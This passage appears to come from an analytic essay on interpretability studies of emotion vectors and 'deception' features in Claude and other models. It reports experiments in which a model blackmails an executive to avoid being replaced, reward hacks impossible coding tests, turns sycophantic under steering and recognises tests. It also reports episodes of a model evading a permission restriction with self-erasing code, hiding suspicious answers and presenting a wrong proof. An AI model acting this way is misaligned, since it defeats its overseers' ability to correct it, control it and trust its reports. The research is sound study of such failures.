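The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being fiction. To remove other confounds, the team recorded activations on deliberately unemotional dialogues and found the directions *p* along which these varied most, taking enough of them to cover half of the variance. They subtracted each emotion vector's component along those directions:

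$$v_e' = v_e - \sum_k (p_k \cdot v_e)\, p_k$$

Researchers usually find an SAE feature before naming it, but they choose the name of an emotion vector before deriving the vector. They then need to find out whether it captures the emotion or something else that distinguishes the stories used to derive it.

In a large collection of other documents, the passages that most activated a vector illustrated the emotion it was labeled with. The vectors also responded sensibly to messages that implied an emotion without naming it. For example, "sad" was active when a user's dog had died. "Loving" was active for all 12 of these messages, including one about a burglar at the door, perhaps because the model was preparing a caring reply.

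### What word associations can explain

A story that never uses the word "desperate" can still contain many words that often appear near it. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested how much such words reveal about a story's emotion. Barenholtz used static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near, and represented each story by the average of its words' embeddings. Anthropic had not released its stories, so he used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written from the same prompt.

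On new topics, these averages identified the right emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. Directions built from just the emotion words, without stories, were right 28–33% of the time, so identifying emotions in such stories is poor evidence that a model represents anything beyond vocabulary.

The arrangement of the vectors is weak evidence for the same reason. The vectors differ most in valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and next in arousal (how intense it is). People's ratings of emotions have the same two main dimensions. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this match as a sanity check and expect simple word embeddings to show something similar.

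Researchers have since applied the method to Google's open-weight Gemma models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) studies a model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) compares three sizes of Gemma 2. Both use stories written by Claude, so the model reading the stories is no longer the one that wrote them. But the second paper includes no steering experiments and explicitly leaves open whether Gemma uses these representations when it writes.

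Barenholtz also re-examines *The Pain Axis* (2026), in which Tagliabue and colleagues report a "pain" direction in 25 open-weight models. This direction is close to the invented "suffering" feature, and "negative event" is again a rival label. It at first seemed distinct from fear, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. But the researchers had built it by subtracting the average of control sentences that included frightening ones, which automatically pushes it away from fear. When they used a neutral baseline instead, the similarity rose from 0.12 to 0.58 for fear and from 0.21 to 0.77 for negative emotion in general.

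The emotion vectors raise a similar concern, because subtracting the average of 171 emotions emphasizes how desperation differs from the others and removes some of what it shares with them.

### The same words with a different dose

Word averages can't explain how the vectors respond to prompts that differ in little but a number. In one pair, a cheerful user has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, reports that the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. The larger dose is life-threatening. The "terrified" vector's activation did not clearly differ between the two prompts in the model's early layers, but in later layers it was higher for the larger dose, especially just before the model's reply.

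The model had to combine the number with the drug to produce this difference, which is the best evidence that the vectors respond to more than vocabulary. The result also makes the label "terrified" harder to justify, because the user isn't terrified. The vector seems to reflect an assessment of the situation, or the alarm that would suit a reply, and "danger" fits about as well. A prompt in which a panicking user has taken a harmless dose would help distinguish the two labels.

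### Preferences between activities

Sofroniew and colleagues next tested whether the vectors affect the model's stated preferences. They wrote 64 activities and asked the model to choose between each pair, in both orders. They used the 4,032 answers to calculate an Elo score for each activity, as is done for chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

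The researchers also measured how active each emotion vector was while the model read each activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. They then steered the model with a vector on half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. Steering with "blissful" raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time after the "blissful" increase and about 15% after the "hostile" decrease.

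Across 35 vectors, the correlation between a vector's activations and the Elo scores predicted the vector's effect under steering (*r* = 0.85). Activity and effect matched much better here than they did for the GPT-2 XL labels. But the vectors are not independent tests. If pleasant vectors raise preferences and unpleasant ones lower them, a single direction for valence could explain most of the result, and "blissful" might have no effect beyond that of "pleasant". The steering was also strong, at half the average length of the model's activations.

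The pattern may not hold for other models. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, cites a similar analysis in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. Across models, the correlation between an emotion vector's valence and its link to preferred tasks ranged from −0.14 to 0.22, while the correlation for arousal ranged from 0.35 to 0.43. Anthropic concluded that the vectors tracked engagement more than pleasure.

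### Blackmail and impossible tests

Some experiments examine misbehaviour. In one, the model plays an AI assistant at a company and learns from emails that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, the model has to write code that passes tests no honest solution can pass. It can admit this or "reward hack", which means satisfying the tests without doing the task. For example, when the model had to sum long lists impossibly fast, it could use a formula that happened to work for most of the test lists.

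The table shows the effect of steering at a strength of 0.05, a tenth of the strength in the preference experiment.

| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

When researchers raised the steering strength of the "desperate" feature from −0.1 to +0.1, reward hacking across seven impossible coding tasks rose from about 5% to about 70%.

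Sofroniew and colleagues report no steering with random directions in their main text, but the other emotion vectors serve as a partial control. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so neither a push of this size nor an unpleasant emotion is enough to increase it. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model then showed few moral reservations. A moderate push towards "angry" also increased it, but with a strong push the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. The graders didn't count this as blackmail, so the blackmail rate can fall even when the model behaves worse.

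Steering away from "desperate" may also push its activation below the normal range, so the 0% blackmail rate doesn't show that ordinary levels of it cause the blackmail in unsteered runs. Some evidence on this comes from six versions of the scenario, each run 50 times. Versions that produced more blackmail also activated "desperate" more, but six is a small sample, and a more threatening prompt could increase both. The experiments also had to use an earlier version of the model, because the final one recognised the scenario as a test so readily that it didn't blackmail anyone.

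Steering the model towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" made it more sycophantic, or inclined to agree with users when it shouldn't, so "calm" is not a general safeguard. When steered strongly towards "loving", the model encouraged a user who believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Steering away from these three emotions made it harsher.

### Whose emotion it is

A vector that is active while Claude writes could represent Claude's emotion, the user's or nobody's in particular. To find out which, the researchers generated dialogues in which the two speakers felt different emotions. They derived four sets of vectors, one for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turn.

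The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were closely similar whether the user or the assistant was speaking. The vectors for the other party's emotion also resembled each other, but the "speaker" and "other" vectors for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular. Results were similar when the speakers were called "Person 1" and "Person 2". Unlike mirror neurons, which respond to the same action by oneself or another, these vectors differ between the speaker and the other party, and each role's vector is reused for any character.

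The vectors from the stories matched the "speaker" set. The "desperate" vector is therefore better understood as representing the emotion relevant to the current speaker's words than as Claude's own desperation. Its activity also changes from one passage to the next. Activity just before a reply predicted the reply's emotional tone (*r* = 0.87) better than activity at the end of the user's message did (*r* = 0.59).

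The team looked for a more lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. Its accuracy across 15 emotions was 39–83%, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But the ordinary passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion. The researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of the dialogues and did not claim that it measured a lasting emotional state. Such a state might still exist in a form that their methods miss.

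### What "functional emotion" claims

Sofroniew and colleagues describe functional emotions as "patterns of expression and behavior modeled after humans under the influence of an emotion", and attribute them to internal representations of emotion concepts. They don't claim that the model feels anything, that its mechanisms resemble those in the brain, or that these representations are the only causes of blackmail and reward hacking.

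In Cummins's terms, this is a causal-role claim. The history of the vectors suggests a somewhat different function. They behave similarly before the model is trained as an assistant, so they probably developed because a character's emotions help predict what the character will say or do. A model that plays an assistant character may then use them to determine what that character does next.

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think the term is still too strong. As psychologists, they describe two main functions of emotions, which are to interpret a situation flexibly and to reorganise how a person thinks and acts. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to move. They accept that Claude does something like the first. On the second, they object that the vectors change what the model writes in the same way as any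 other information in the prompt.

This objection identifies missing evidence, but its claim that steering doesn't change the model's attention also needs evidence. A language model performs a fixed sequence of operations for each token, but how much it uses each earlier part of the text varies. Researchers could check whether steering with "afraid" makes the model concentrate on threats and whether the effect lasts.

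They also argue that a consistent vector for each emotion fits badly with findings that human brain activity varies from one instance of fear to another. This argument is less convincing because the method averages about 1,200 stories into each vector, which would produce a consistent vector even if the stories varied greatly. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reaches the similar but milder conclusion that the strongest evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete emotions.

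### Rivals to "desperate"

"Urgent" and "high stakes" could also explain much of the blackmail result, since the assistant has only minutes left and faces replacement. Peiris proposes a broader alternative, that the vectors detect features of the situation, such as an agent running out of options, which people happen to describe in emotional language. The invented passages in the table would help distinguish these labels.

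| Passage | "Desperate" | "Urgent" | "High stakes" | "No good options" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheerful commuter jogs for a train that leaves in a minute | inactive | active | inactive | inactive |
| A surgeon performs a routine heart operation without hurrying | inactive | inactive | active | inactive |
| A dying patient with no treatments left is at peace | inactive | inactive | active | active |
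| A fan has asked everyone and still begs for a ticket to a sold-out concert next year | active | inactive | inactive | active |

The published results only partly fill this gap. The "desperate" vector became more active as the model repeatedly failed the list task, and less active once the hack worked. The task had no deadline for finishing and little was at stake, so this pattern counts against the labels "urgent" and "high stakes", but it fits "no good options". However, "urgent" is among the words that the vector promotes most, and the vector also became active when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient.

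Peiris also cites evidence from the Mythos Preview system card. When the model was trying to prove something unprovable, "desperate" rose during its honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial way out. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds satisfaction odd here because the model had achieved nothing. But people are often satisfied with wrong answers, so this episode doesn't favour either account.

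Another finding fits the emotion labels less well. Steering with either "paranoid", an emotion, or "perfectionist", a personality trait, made the model stop and think before destructive actions. A shared shift towards caution would explain this more simply than two separate psychological effects.

Peiris also argues that if desperation had caused the reward hacking, the steered model should have sounded desperate, and it didn't. This assumes that an emotion has to show in what someone writes. Steering with "desperate" sharply increased reward hacking while the model's tone stayed composed, but Peiris reports the reverse, that the tone changed and the behaviour did not.

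The two accounts may be more similar than they seem. Many psychologists think that emotions arise from appraisals, which are judgements about a situation, including whether the person can control it. "Desperate" largely means caring about a goal and seeing no acceptable way to reach it. The accounts clearly differ only when the emotion doesn't match the situation, as with the peaceful patient.

Researchers could derive a "no good options" vector from stories about people who calmly accept having no good options, then steer the model with the part of it perpendicular to the "desperate" vector. If this raised the blackmail rate as much as steering with "desperate" does, the emotion label would be hard to defend. If it had no effect, but the part of "desperate" perpendicular to "no good options" still raised the rate, Peiris's alternative would be doubtful.

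### Deception features and claims of experience

A label matters even more when researchers use it to decide whether to believe a model's statements. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) prompted GPT, Claude and Gemini models to attend to their own processing. The models reliably gave first-person reports of experience. They nearly always denied having any experience when given comparison prompts, including some that directly raised the idea of consciousness.

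The researchers then steered SAE features related to deception and role-play in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Suppressing these features made claims of experience much more common, and amplifying them made the claims much rarer. If the claims were role-play, as one might expect, suppressing the features should have made the claims rarer.

The conclusion that the model claims experience when it is being honest, and that its usual denials are lies, assumes that "deception" labels the features' function, and specifically that they make the model say things it represents as false. Features with other functions would produce the same result.

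| What the features might do | Why suppressing them could increase the claims |
|---|---|
| Make the model say what it represents as false | It stops hiding how it represents itself |
| Help it play the assistant it was trained to be | It writes more like the people in its training text, who have experiences |
| Make it resist what a prompt seems to want | It goes along with a prompt that invites such reports |
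| Produce disclaimers | It leaves out the usual denial |

Berg and colleagues have a partial reply to the third possibility. Prompts about consciousness usually produced denials, so the models weren't agreeing with every hint. But suppressing the features might make a model more agreeable than usual. Amplifying them reverses the effect, which makes general damage less likely but doesn't favour any row of the table. Steering with the deception features and the role-play features separately would be more informative than steering with them together.

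The "AI self-disclaimer" feature in Qwen is another reason for caution, since pushing it in either direction made disclaimers rarer. Names taken from activating examples can also be too specific. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that seemed to mean "God" but might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

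If suppression also made the model more truthful about ordinary facts, that would support the first row, but it wouldn't show that the claims of experience are true, because a model can be sincere about itself and wrong. A more direct test would use questions about the model that have known answers, such as whether it ate breakfast or what it is wearing. Sofroniew and colleagues mention that Claude Sonnet 3.7 once claimed to be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. If suppressing the "deception" features produced more false claims of this kind as well as more claims of experience, the second row would look much more likely than the first.

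Berg and colleagues show that these features affect how often the model claims to be conscious, which is interesting whether or not "deception" is the right name for the features. They say that their findings are not direct evidence of consciousness.

### Investigating what a model was "thinking"

Labels like these now matter outside research papers. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted towards work with more immediate safety uses, including investigating incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey, who also supervised the emotion study, writes that such investigations "often hinge on what a model was 'thinking' when it acted", or on which circumstances drove its decision.

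Another reason he gives for looking inside models is that their written reasoning may reveal less as they become more capable. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The reward hacking under "desperate" steering illustrates the danger, because the text stayed composed and someone who read only the transcript would have seen no sign of the change that caused the hacking.

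The Mythos Preview system card shows how the choice of labels can shape an investigation. In one episode, the model used code that erased itself to get around a restriction on its permissions, and in another it widened a confidence interval so that its answer wouldn't look suspicious. According to Peiris, Anthropic reported SAE features for these episodes, with labels such as "concealment" and "avoiding suspicion", but no emotion vectors, while for the failed proof it reported emotion vectors but no SAE features.

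Peiris suggests applying both methods to both kinds of episode. If the emotion vectors didn't activate during concealment, a monitor that checked only for desperation would miss the concealment. This wouldn't show that "desperate" is the wrong label in the reward-hacking cases, since people can also conceal things without being desperate.

The label also affects the remedy. Suppose "desperate" is highly active just before a model breaks into another system. An investigator who takes the name literally might recommend training the model to stay calm, while one who reads it as "no good options" might recommend giving the model a way to report that a task is impossible. Both could test their remedy by rerunning the episode many times, with and without the change, and counting the break-ins. These reruns give more direct evidence about the circumstances of the decision than the vector's name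 does, but only if the model behaves as it did in the original incident. Anthropic could not use the blackmail scenario with the final version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model recognised it too readily.
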